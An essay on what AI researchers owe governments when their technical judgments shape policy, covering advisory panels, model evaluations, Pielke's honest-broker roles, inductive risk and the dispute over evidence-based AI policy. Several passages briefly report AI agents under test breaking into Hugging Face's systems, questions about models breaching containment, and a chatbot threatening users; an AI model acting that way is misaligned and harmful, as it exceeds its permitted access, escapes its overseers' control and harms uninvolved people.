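# What AI Researchers Owe When Their Technical Judgments Guide Policy

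## How researchers come to advise on AI policy, and where their duties come from

Governments that want to regulate or prepare for artificial intelligence depend on a fairly small group of researchers to tell them what AI systems can do and how they might fail. Some of these researchers work in machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, which underlies nearly all current AI. Others work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Few hold public office. They move between universities, nonprofits, government institutes and companies, and may advise a government from any of these places.

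An *adviser* here is any researcher whose technical judgment a government or legislature relies on, with or without a formal post. A *developer* is a company that builds and releases AI models. A *model evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, which officials often use to judge risk. An *assessment* is a report in which a group of experts summarises current knowledge for policymakers. AI advisers have nothing as settled as the licences and disciplinary tribunals that govern doctors and lawyers who advise the public. What they owe the people who rely on them depends a good deal on how their judgment came to influence policy.

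### Routes into policy

The most visible way researchers come to advise on AI policy is by sitting on an official panel. In the autumn of 2026, the members of the EU's AI Act Scientific Panel contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office is the European Commission unit that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked both developers to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU had felt the effects and what they had changed since. Panel members could not compel an answer, but they helped decide what the regulator would find out.

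Officials may also act on a model evaluation, sometimes within days. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested it on hacking challenges and simulated attacks on computer networks. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a step up over earlier models. On 15 April two ministers passed the warning on to business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that the capabilities of the most advanced models were "doubling every 4 months, compared to every 8 months previously", and urged company boards to discuss cyber security at their next meeting.

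The measurement behind that sentence is much narrower. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defines the length of each task in a suite of self-contained hacking exercises as the time a human expert would need for it. The institute then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, under a cap on how much text the model may process. Experts timed a little over a third of the tasks, and the rest have estimated times. In February the institute's estimate of the doubling time for this length was 4.7 months. None of these qualifications reached the business leaders. The omission probably did little harm in this case, since the ministers would still have advised them to get the basics of security right if the doubling time had been eight months, but the difference could matter for other decisions.

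The United States has a similar arrangement. NIST, the federal standards institute, says its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with developers that let it evaluate models before public release.

Researchers also advise policymakers through testimony, which is an older route. In July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation, the AI agents being tested (programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the threat on 30 September. One witness was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who had resigned partly to speak more freely. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told the senators that leading developers were trying to automate AI research itself, and gave a personal guess of about 50 percent that they would succeed by the end of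 2028. Other briefings are private. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported in advance that senators of both parties were due to meet two weeks before the hearing with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an investigator of the Hugging Face breach.

Researchers can also advise without an invitation, by signing a public letter. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

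The nonprofit's lobbying arm went further the following year and co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that proposes a bill and works on its text with the legislator who carries it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but the bill shows how technical judgment enters a statute. It applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and few legislators could have said whether that was the right number.

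Finally, advice can come from inside an AI developer. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography standards, after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and that they would not name the algorithms or their methods. They had reasons for the secrecy, but it means that hardly anyone outside the companies and the governments they informed can check the claim.

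### The three main expert bodies

The oldest of the standing efforts is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments started at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its mandate is to synthesise the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI (models that can perform a wide variety of tasks) without recommending particular policies. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, a year after the first. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the writing team of over 30 members, and more than 100 experts advised on the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

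In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the panel's 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, to publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. They may also publish shorter thematic briefs. The mandate excludes military uses of AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 from a list that the Secretary-General had drawn from more than 2,600 applicants, and no UN office reviews or approves their findings. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and a brief on the Hugging Face breach in September. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

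The EU's panel is closest to enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of its 60 members on 1 June 2026. They serve renewable two-year terms, advise the AI Office and national authorities on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models, and help the authorities that police the market. They can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk if a simple majority of members agrees. The panel's secretariat must publish its alerts, opinions and recommendations unless doing so would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests.

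### Why advising brings duties

Other researchers can test a claim made in a paper, but a minister who hears the same claim from the researcher usually cannot. A senator could not have tested Kokotajlo's 50 percent figure in the hearing room, for example. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a layperson can have good reason to believe something without having any of the evidence, provided there is good reason to think that an expert has it. Policymakers mostly use science this way, and it is hard to see how they could do otherwise. But whether the layperson's belief is sound then depends on the expert's conduct, specifically on whether the expert looked carefully, reported the awkward results along with the convenient ones, and kept to subjects that he or she understands.

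A researcher whose proposed threshold ends up in a bill also has more influence on the law than a voter does, though nobody elected them. I think most people would accept that researchers should be impartial even though lobbyists and newspaper owners, who also have more influence than ordinary voters, are not expected to be. The difference lies in why people listen to researchers.

Policymakers listen to an adviser because they assume the adviser's judgment comes from the evidence. An adviser who benefits from that assumption cannot also claim a lobbyist's freedom to argue one side, because policymakers know who pays the lobbyist and discount the lobbyist's arguments accordingly.

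Advisers also rarely bear the consequences of their mistakes. One who overstates a danger may deprive firms and their customers of a useful product, and one who understates it may expose people who have never heard of the model. Philosophers of science call the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*, and the harm each error would do affects how much evidence one should demand. AI testing can affect outsiders too, as when OpenAI's agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

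Elected officials still make the decisions, which limits what an adviser has to answer for. How much risk a country should accept is for the minister to decide, but a minister can hardly be blamed for missing a flaw in a test that only the tester could have seen. An adviser's duty therefore grows with how much others rely on the adviser's judgment. One signature among hundreds on a public letter adds little, and readers can recognise the letter as advocacy. The head of a testing team has a much greater duty when the team's result triggers a government warning.

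### Law, contract, code and conscience

Some of these duties are legally binding. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires members of the EU panel to carry out their responsibilities themselves, complete the tasks they accept, protect confidential information, stay independent of AI providers, and declare their interests. The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality. In the US, federal law makes it a crime for witnesses before Congress to lie to a committee, but it does not punish honest mistakes, even seriously misleading ones.

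Rules on expert advisers' interests commonly use four terms. A *conflict of interest* is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money, could sway an adviser's judgment or reasonably appear to. A *declaration of interests* is a written statement of the ties and holdings that could create a conflict. *Recusal* means stepping out of a particular discussion or decision because of a conflict, and *divestment* means selling or giving up the holding that causes it.

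Other duties come from a contract or from terms of appointment. Candidates for the UN panel had to promise to take a substantial part in its meetings, drafting and reviewing, and to disclose their conflicts of interest. The General Assembly's resolution sets no penalty for a member who breaks the promise. An employment contract also creates duties, and if the employer is an AI developer, these may conflict with telling the public what it needs to hear.

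Professional codes apply to more people but are less binding. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, adopted its current code of ethics in 2018. The code gives members "a special responsibility to provide objective, credible evaluations and testimony" and requires them to work only within their areas of competence. Both rules fit the work of advising on AI policy. The ACM can expel members who violate them, but people don't need to be members or hold a licence to build an AI model or brief a senator about one.

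Where none of these regimes applies, researchers' duties rest on ethics alone. This includes most of what they do when helping to draft a bill, signing a letter or taking a call from a legislator's aide. The same person can fall under several regimes at once. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, and the European Commission lists him as a member of the EU panel. A careless statement about a model's risks would be equally misleading in all three roles, but only the EU panel's written rules provide for dismissal, and they are aimed at lapses of independence and confidentiality.

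### Accountable to whom?

In 2007 the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences, whether formal, such as dismissal or a fine, or informal, such as public embarrassment. This is stricter than using the word to mean simply good behaviour, because people who behave well are not accountable in Bovens's sense unless they must explain their conduct to someone and could face consequences as a result.

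AI advisers fit the definition to varying degrees. The Commission is a forum for members of the EU panel because it can question a member's independence, reach a view and end the appointment. Senators are a forum for a witness only for an afternoon. They can question the witness and form a judgment, but a witness who gives a poor but honest forecast faces little worse than not being invited back.

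A researcher with no formal post is hard to hold accountable. The employer can demand explanations and impose consequences, but it will judge the advice by its own interests, and when the employer is a developer, the adviser may need to go against those interests. Fellow researchers are competent to judge the advice, but their institutions mostly examine papers, and a conference reviewer never sees what an author told a legislative aide. Journalists and the public can ask questions, but the adviser has no obligation to answer, and they can't ask about a private briefing that left no record. Bovens's scheme includes professional and social forums like these, but whether they amount to accountability varies from case to case. A public error may have serious consequences for a well-known scientist, while someone who quietly suggested a number for a draft bill will probably face none.

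### Three older kinds of expert

Other fields have faced this problem for longer, and three make useful comparisons because their experts have different roles in policy decisions. Central bankers set interest rates themselves. Authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN climate body, assess the research literature and leave decisions to governments. Pandemic advisers, such as the members of the UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), give ministers answers within days that might otherwise take months to establish.

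In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) describes the IPCC's procedure as a model for AI. Governments and organisations nominate experts, a bureau selects authors for expertise and balance, and drafts go through several rounds of external review. The authors use *calibrated language*, in which words such as "likely" correspond to stated ranges of probability.

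| | Who appoints | What they publish | What can bring a sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Central bankers** (European Central Bank, executive board) | The European Council, for a single eight-year term | Interest-rate decisions, accounts of meetings, economic projections | Serious misconduct, for which the EU's Court of Justice can retire a member. A poor rate decision is no ground for removal |
| **IPCC authors** | The IPCC's bureau, from nominations by governments and organisations | Assessment reports, with review comments and responses | An unresolved conflict of interest, which can exclude an author. A mistaken finding leads to a correction |
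| **Pandemic advisers** (SAGE) | The government's chief scientific adviser, who invites participants to suit the emergency | Papers and minutes, though the first minutes came out only in May 2020 | No formal penalty for advice. Invitations can stop, and a public inquiry can compel evidence |

Even the central bankers, who hold by far the most power of the three, do not formally lose their posts for an honest mistake. Sanctions are for misconduct. This seems right, since experts who could lose their jobs for being wrong would have a strong reason to say as little as possible. The quality of their judgment therefore has to be protected in other ways, chiefly through publication and the questions that follow.

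### Where AI departs from the older cases

Much of the knowledge an AI adviser needs belongs to the companies whose products are at issue. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that the private sector produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025. Developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and despite some legal disclosure requirements, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that without independent testing of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

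Companies that cooperate voluntarily can stop doing so. Anthropic had worked with the AI Security Institute before, but it declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 ahead of release, Ticong (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, citing the *Financial Times*. The Senate subcommittee that heard Kokotajlo had also invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he declined, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The senators therefore learned about OpenAI's agents from people outside the company.

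The concentration of knowledge also makes it hard to choose advisers. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists staff of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, while the EU bars people whose employment or contract with a provider could affect their independence. The UN gets advisers who know how frontier laboratories work, but they are open to the suspicion that they will go easy on their employers. The EU avoids that suspicion but has to ask developers for more of its inside knowledge.

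The other difference is that findings about AI go out of date faster. The IPCC has produced six assessment reports in 37 years, and a finding in one of them can usually stand until the next. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and then two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. Results can also change between versions of the same model, as when a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

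Published assessments also go out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. In July the UN panel cited a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that rate held, a legislator using the February figure in October would have had a number two to four times too low, even though Bengio and colleagues had made no mistake.

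Policymakers therefore face what both assessments call the *evidence dilemma*, a choice between acting on AI risks before the evidence is in and waiting until it may be too late. An adviser cannot remove the dilemma but can make it worse, for instance by presenting an early estimate as settled or by declining to give any estimate until policymakers can no longer use it.

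## Choosing a role and separating findings from value judgments

Before offering evidence, an adviser has to decide which question to answer and in what capacity. A minister who asks whether a new AI model is dangerous may want to know what the model can do, how likely somebody is to misuse it, what the government could do about that, or what the adviser would do in the minister's place. A researcher may be the country's leading expert on the first question but no better qualified than any other citizen to answer the last. Unless the adviser and the minister agree on the question, the minister can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

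### Pielke's four roles

The usual terms for this choice come from *The Honest Broker* (2007), by the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. He restates them in a later newsletter, *SERIES: Making sense of science in policy and politics*.

A *pure scientist* publishes research and leaves others to find a use for it. In AI, this might be someone who works out how a neural network stores facts, posts the paper and declines invitations to give briefings. Pielke doubts that the role lasts long, because funders usually expect research to be relevant to something.

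A *science arbiter* answers a decision-maker's factual questions when scientific methods can settle them. The AI Security Institute did this when it tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could complete simulated attacks on computer networks.

An *issue advocate* tries to narrow the decision-maker's choice, often to a single option. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm did this when it co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill on large models. Pielke thinks advocacy is healthy in a democracy and doesn't ask scientists to avoid it.

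An *honest broker of policy alternatives* clarifies or widens the range of choices, much as a travel website lists available flights without recommending a destination. A broker advising on SB 1047 would have compared the bill with a disclosure law, a liability rule, more money for government testing and no new law, and described the likely effects of each. The nearest real case is probably the expert group that Governor Newsom convened when he vetoed the bill. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), takes no position on any particular bill. It does favour some approaches over others, notably more transparency from developers, so the group was not a pure broker.

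Pielke adds a fifth figure, the *stealth issue advocate*, who argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. Suppose a researcher wants SB 1047 to pass and tells a committee that science has shown models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be dangerous. The bill's threshold was a judgment about where to start regulating, and no experiment had shown that danger begins there. A researcher who opposes the bill does the same by telling the committee that the science does not support regulation. In the book's last chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (2007), Pielke warned that issue advocacy threatened to crowd out the other roles and often took this hidden form.

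The right role depends on the decision. Pielke contrasts people who hear that a tornado is coming with the same people debating whether to allow abortion. When the tornado is coming, they all want to survive, so information about its path more or less settles what they should do. No amount of information would settle the abortion debate. Arbiters are useful when people share goals and the facts are fairly certain, while brokers and advocates are more useful when people disagree about goals and the facts are unclear.

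AI policy raises both kinds of question, sometimes in a single hearing. Whether a model can find a flaw in a piece of banking software is a factual question, like the one about the tornado. Whether a company should be free to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which nobody can recall once they are public) depends partly on facts about misuse and partly on how much one values open research relative to security. A witness can answer the first question as an arbiter and then argue a position on the second, but should tell the committee when they switch.

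### Objections to the scheme

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how science and government interact, reviewed Pielke's book for American Scientist (2008) and found its classification too simple. The line between tornado questions and abortion questions moves as people learn more. For example, burning coal was once a matter of taste and cost, but climate science has shown it to be more like a known hazard.

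Jasanoff also denied that offering more options always serves the public. In 1984 a British commission on embryo research drew a line at 14 days, allowing regulated experiments before it and none after. By narrowing the options, the commission helped to calm a dispute that a wider choice might have prolonged. Jasanoff would rather have experts act as brokers of *scientific* alternatives and be open about the limits of what they know.

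A broker also has power over policy through deciding which options to list. *Roles for scientists in policymaking* (Roussos, 2023) sets out a policy decision as a table, with a row for each option, a column for each way the world might turn out, and a consequence in each cell. Its example is replacing London's flood barrier. If scientists tell officials that sea levels may rise by 70 to 90 centimetres, engineers will design barriers for that range, and the new designs then determine which further estimates officials ask for. Scientists therefore help to fill in every part of the table. An AI adviser who never mentions that a model might copy itself to outside computers leaves a column out of the table, and the minister will not know to ask about it.

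Pielke accepts part of this. He thinks one person can rarely be an arbiter or a broker on a heated subject, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant. He thinks committees do both jobs better. This is a serious limitation in AI policy, where a legislator's aide often phones one researcher they happen to know.

The sociologist Taylor Dotson goes further, questioning whether experts should aim to be non-partisan at all. In *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (2022), he takes up the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea of a *thoughtful partisan*, who admits to serving particular interests but looks for arrangements that opponents can accept. One of his examples is a Massachusetts institute that helps firms find affordable substitutes for toxic chemicals instead of first proving each chemical harmful. An AI researcher would do similar work by devising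 a way for outsiders to test a model without seeing the developer's trade secrets. The role suits negotiation better than giving expert evidence, though, because a regulator who needs to know whether the model is safe still needs an impartial expert.

Advocates supply much of what regulators read. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments on US federal AI policy, found that commenters from universities, government and civil society cited more research and law than others did. An agency that reads only the comments it receives therefore relies on whoever chose to write.

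Despite these objections, Pielke's scheme is still useful, though more as a set of questions than as job descriptions. Advisers can always say whether they are answering a factual question, laying out options or recommending one. But the scheme doesn't settle whether the factual answers are themselves free of value judgments.

### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot fully separate their findings from value judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts or rejects one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound, and the difference between the two standards is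 ethical.

Suppose a government must decide whether to impose a precaution against some AI-enabled harm. Acting needlessly counts as a loss of 1 unit, failing to act when the harm comes counts as a loss of 20, and the right decision in either case counts as no loss. If the probability of harm is *p*, the expected loss is 1 × (1 − *p*) from acting and 20 × *p* from not acting. Acting has the lower expected loss when 20*p* exceeds 1 − *p*, which happens when *p* is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. If failing to act counts as a loss of only 3, the threshold is 1/4, or 25 percent.

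Now suppose the adviser puts the probability at 10 percent.

| Cost of failing to act | Act when probability exceeds | Expected cost of acting at 10% | Expected cost of not acting at 10% | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 5% | 0.9 | 2.0 | Act |
| 3 | 25% | 0.9 | 0.3 | Don't act |

An adviser who reports "no significant risk" has chosen the second row for the policymaker, just as one who reports "significant risk" has chosen the first. The adviser may not notice making this choice, and the policymaker can't tell that it was made.

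In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave decisions to the people who have to make them. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The same evidence might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children, so a scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe will mislead either the doctor or the vet, while a probability would let each make their own decision.

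Separating findings from value judgments works well for model evaluations, because people with different stakes use the same result. A 10 percent chance that a model would help a novice carry out a serious attack matters differently to a company that can monitor users and cut them off than to one about to publish the weights. An adviser who reports 10 percent can inform both. The adviser can also tell a minister that, at 10 percent, a precaution is worthwhile if a missed attack would be more than nine times as bad as a needless precaution. The minister still makes the value judgment, which is whether a missed attack would be that much worse.

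Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 10 percent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 10 percent, which requires deciding that the evidence for that number is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his own view. He also conceded that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to get probabilities from evidence, and that physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them.

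Rudner's rejoinder has some practical merit. If an adviser estimates a probability of 3 to 12 percent, narrowing that range matters a great deal when the threshold for action is 5 percent and hardly at all when it is 25 percent. Even an adviser who only reports probabilities has to consider the stakes in deciding when to stop investigating.

Heather Douglas gave the fuller answer to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argued that scientists have some responsibility for the foreseeable results of being wrong, because people treat their statements as authoritative and act on them. Her more original argument is that scientists take inductive risks well before they report anything, when they choose a method, classify the data and interpret the results. Decision-makers never see most of these choices, so they can't make them in the scientists' place.

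Douglas uses the example of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In a 1978 study, researchers fed it to rats, with 50 females at each dose, and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists have evaluated the same slides three times, because some growths were borderline and they had to decide which counted as cancer. The lowest dose produced no detectable increase in tumours. Dioxin might be harmless below some threshold, but 50 rats are too few to reveal an increase of 1 percent, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that did not, such as the United States.

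Evaluators face the same choices when they test AI models. They decide how many attempts a model gets, how hard to try to draw out its abilities, and whether a nearly successful attack counts as a success. If a model fails in all 50 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be almost 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Evaluators who report that the model "cannot" do the task hide that possibility. They may also hide it by reporting a low probability, if they treated the observed rate of zero as the true rate.

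Philosophers still disagree about how much this proves. Some defend Jeffrey by arguing that deciding how to act requires ethical values but deciding what to believe does not. Others have reworked Rudner's argument to apply specifically to advisers. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) that advisers must express their opinions in a form policymakers can use, and that fitting opinions to that form involves value judgments. For example, an adviser who must choose a phrase from a fixed scale will sometimes have an opinion that falls between two phrases.

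Douglas explicitly says that wanting something to be true is no argument that it is. In her account, values help to decide how much evidence to require, but they never count as evidence themselves. The sensible working rule for an adviser is to follow Jeffrey as far as possible by giving the probability, and then to disclose which testing choices could have changed it and which kind of error those choices were meant to avoid. The minister also needs to know if the precaution would only partly work. In the first row of the table, a precaution that costs 1 whether or not the harm comes becomes worthwhile at nearly 10 percent, instead of 5, if it prevents only half of the harm.

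### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Researchers' sharpest public disagreement about AI policy is over how much evidence to require, and it stems from the evidence dilemma. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to companies having information that governments lack. It adds that slow institutions and competition between developers would cause problems even if the evidence were complete.

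In 2024 opponents of SB 1047 argued mainly that the bill lacked supporting evidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models, and Newsom's veto message said regulation had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies.

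Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies disclose selectively. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft never published an account of what had gone wrong. Researchers study what they can measure, so they find a model's openly offensive statements more easily than its subtle biases. A record of safe operation can mislead, as the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights did. AI companies also produce or fund much of the research. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore systematically neglect some problems.

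Casper and colleagues also recall that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies demanded more proof to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to think that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how developers do it, for instance by requiring them to register models or report incidents. Ignorance may be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but Casper and colleagues regard it as a reason to adopt process regulation now, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures and count nine fully in place in the EU in February 2025, compared with one in the United States.

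The strongest argument on the other side is that unnecessary restrictions can also do harm. A ban or a licensing system is hard to undo, and if the risk has little to do with AI, the restriction may impose a heavy burden and prevent nothing. Bommasani and his co-authors therefore wanted research on *marginal risk*, the danger an AI model adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as a search engine. Without that research, a government can't tell whether to restrict the model or protect the target. Better software security, for example, would reduce the damage from hacking whether or not the hackers used AI.

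By July 2025 the two camps had moved closer. That month Bommasani and 19 co-authors published an article in *Science*. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), he explained that they wanted policy to speed up the production of evidence, so that a lack of it would not paralyse governments. He acknowledged that people had used calls for evidence to obstruct regulation. The group wanted developers to disclose more about how they reduce risks, outsiders to test models before release, and the law to protect researchers who test models in good faith. Most of this overlaps with Casper and colleagues' list. That September, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

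The threshold calculation shows why the two positions can be compatible. Suppose that failing to act still causes a loss of 20 and that a needless ban would cause a loss of 10. The government should then impose the ban only if the probability of harm exceeds a third. A needless reporting rule might cause a loss of 0.1, which gives a threshold of about half a percent. That threshold is too low, since a report prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, but even after a large correction it would remain below the threshold for the ban.

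Disagreement remains about particular measures. Casper and colleagues call the cost of mistakenly covering some companies under a registration rule practically negligible, which is an empirical claim that small developers might dispute. They also answer the worry that process rules will lead to heavier ones by saying that any later regulation would come from voters and legislators persuaded by the evidence. This is a good point about democracy, but it won't reassure a company that expects voters and legislators to misread the evidence. SB 1047 included both kinds of rule, combining reporting duties with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so neither side's general principle settled whether it deserved to pass.

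Casper and colleagues also objected that five of the 2024 essay's 17 authors had business affiliations that it did not disclose, including one as a vice president at Meta. This doesn't refute the essay, but it bears on how much readers should rely on its authors' view of what counts as enough.

A claim that there is or isn't enough evidence is never purely a scientific finding, so an adviser who makes one should say what the evidence is or isn't enough for. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 showed that AI agents under test could get into an outside company's systems, which was still an open question when the two groups wrote, but it did not settle how much a government should spend or forbid to prevent another breach.

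### "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive"

Expert panels usually try to stay out of such disputes by adopting a formula. The IPCC describes its climate assessments as policy-relevant and policy-neutral but never policy-prescriptive, and the UN's AI panel has a similar mandate. The formula is attractive because it keeps governments involved and reminds the authors that they are unelected.

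Climate scientists have found it hard to separate findings from value judgments. In 2001 IPCC authors included a chart, known as the "burning embers", whose colours deepen with warming to show where they judged various impacts would become serious. They meant it to help governments decide for themselves what level of warming was dangerous. A reviewer for the US government thought that even implying there was enough evidence for such a decision came close to prescribing policy, while other reviewers thought the chart placed the danger at too high a temperature. When governments met to approve the version prepared for the 2014 report, Britain asked the authors to delete dotted lines that related the chart to temperature targets, so that it would look neutral. Pielke's criticism is harsher. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology,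 says he accuses the IPCC of stealth issue advocacy.

The UN's AI panel met a version of this criticism a week after publishing its preliminary report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, ask why the panel gave prominence to the most advanced models and to catastrophic risk, and much less space to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of its best-known members. They don't doubt those members' integrity. Their complaint is that the panel never explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers can't tell a considered judgment from an accident of membership. (They also object to how the panel handled dissent among its members, which is a separate problem.)

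Tucker and colleagues are right that the ranking is a value judgment. Two people who agree on every fact will rank the risks differently if one cares most about the worst possible outcome and the other about people whom AI is already harming. But a panel with limited pages has to rank the risks, and the order that Tucker and colleagues seem to prefer would also need a defence. The Hugging Face breach, weeks after the report came out, gave the panel's emphasis some support, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about method.

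A more modest version of the formula is defensible. A panel can say what would probably follow from each option, given a stated goal, without recommending the goal. It can't claim to be neutral about what it chose to discuss, so it should publish the criteria it used to choose topics and to leave out risks.

### Does advocacy cost scientists trust?

Many researchers avoid recommending policies because they expect to lose credibility. Messling (2020) observes in the doctoral thesis *How can climate scientists engage in policy advocacy...* that the mere suspicion of bias can deter them. Experimental evidence suggests that the risk to credibility depends on the kind of advocacy.

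Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, randomly assigned 1,235 American adults to read one of six Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist. The posts ranged from a plain research finding to a call for a specific policy. Participants rated the scientist about equally credible in five of the six groups, including the one that read a call to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. They rated him less credible only when he called for more nuclear plants. Trust in climate scientists in general did not differ significantly between the groups. These results are reassuring, but each participant read only one post, and a scientist who campaigns for years may be judged differently.

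Partisan endorsement looks much worse. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following summer, Zhang (2023, *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*) told a random part of a sample of 4,260 Americans about it. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and scientists in general less, and their requests for *Nature* articles on vaccines fell by more than a third. Biden supporters' trust barely changed, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024, *Politicized Scientists*) found a similar loss of credibility for individual academics. They showed about 1,700 Americans profiles of academics with varying political posts, and respondents rated the neutral ones most credible. Credibility fell as the posts became more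 strongly partisan, on both the left and the right.

People also disagree about how involved scientists should be in policy. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Trust was moderately high, averaging 3.62 on a five-point scale. About 52 percent thought scientists should be more involved in policymaking, and 49 percent thought they should actively advocate specific policies. These are opinions about advocacy in general, so they don't show how trust changes when a particular scientist advocates a policy.

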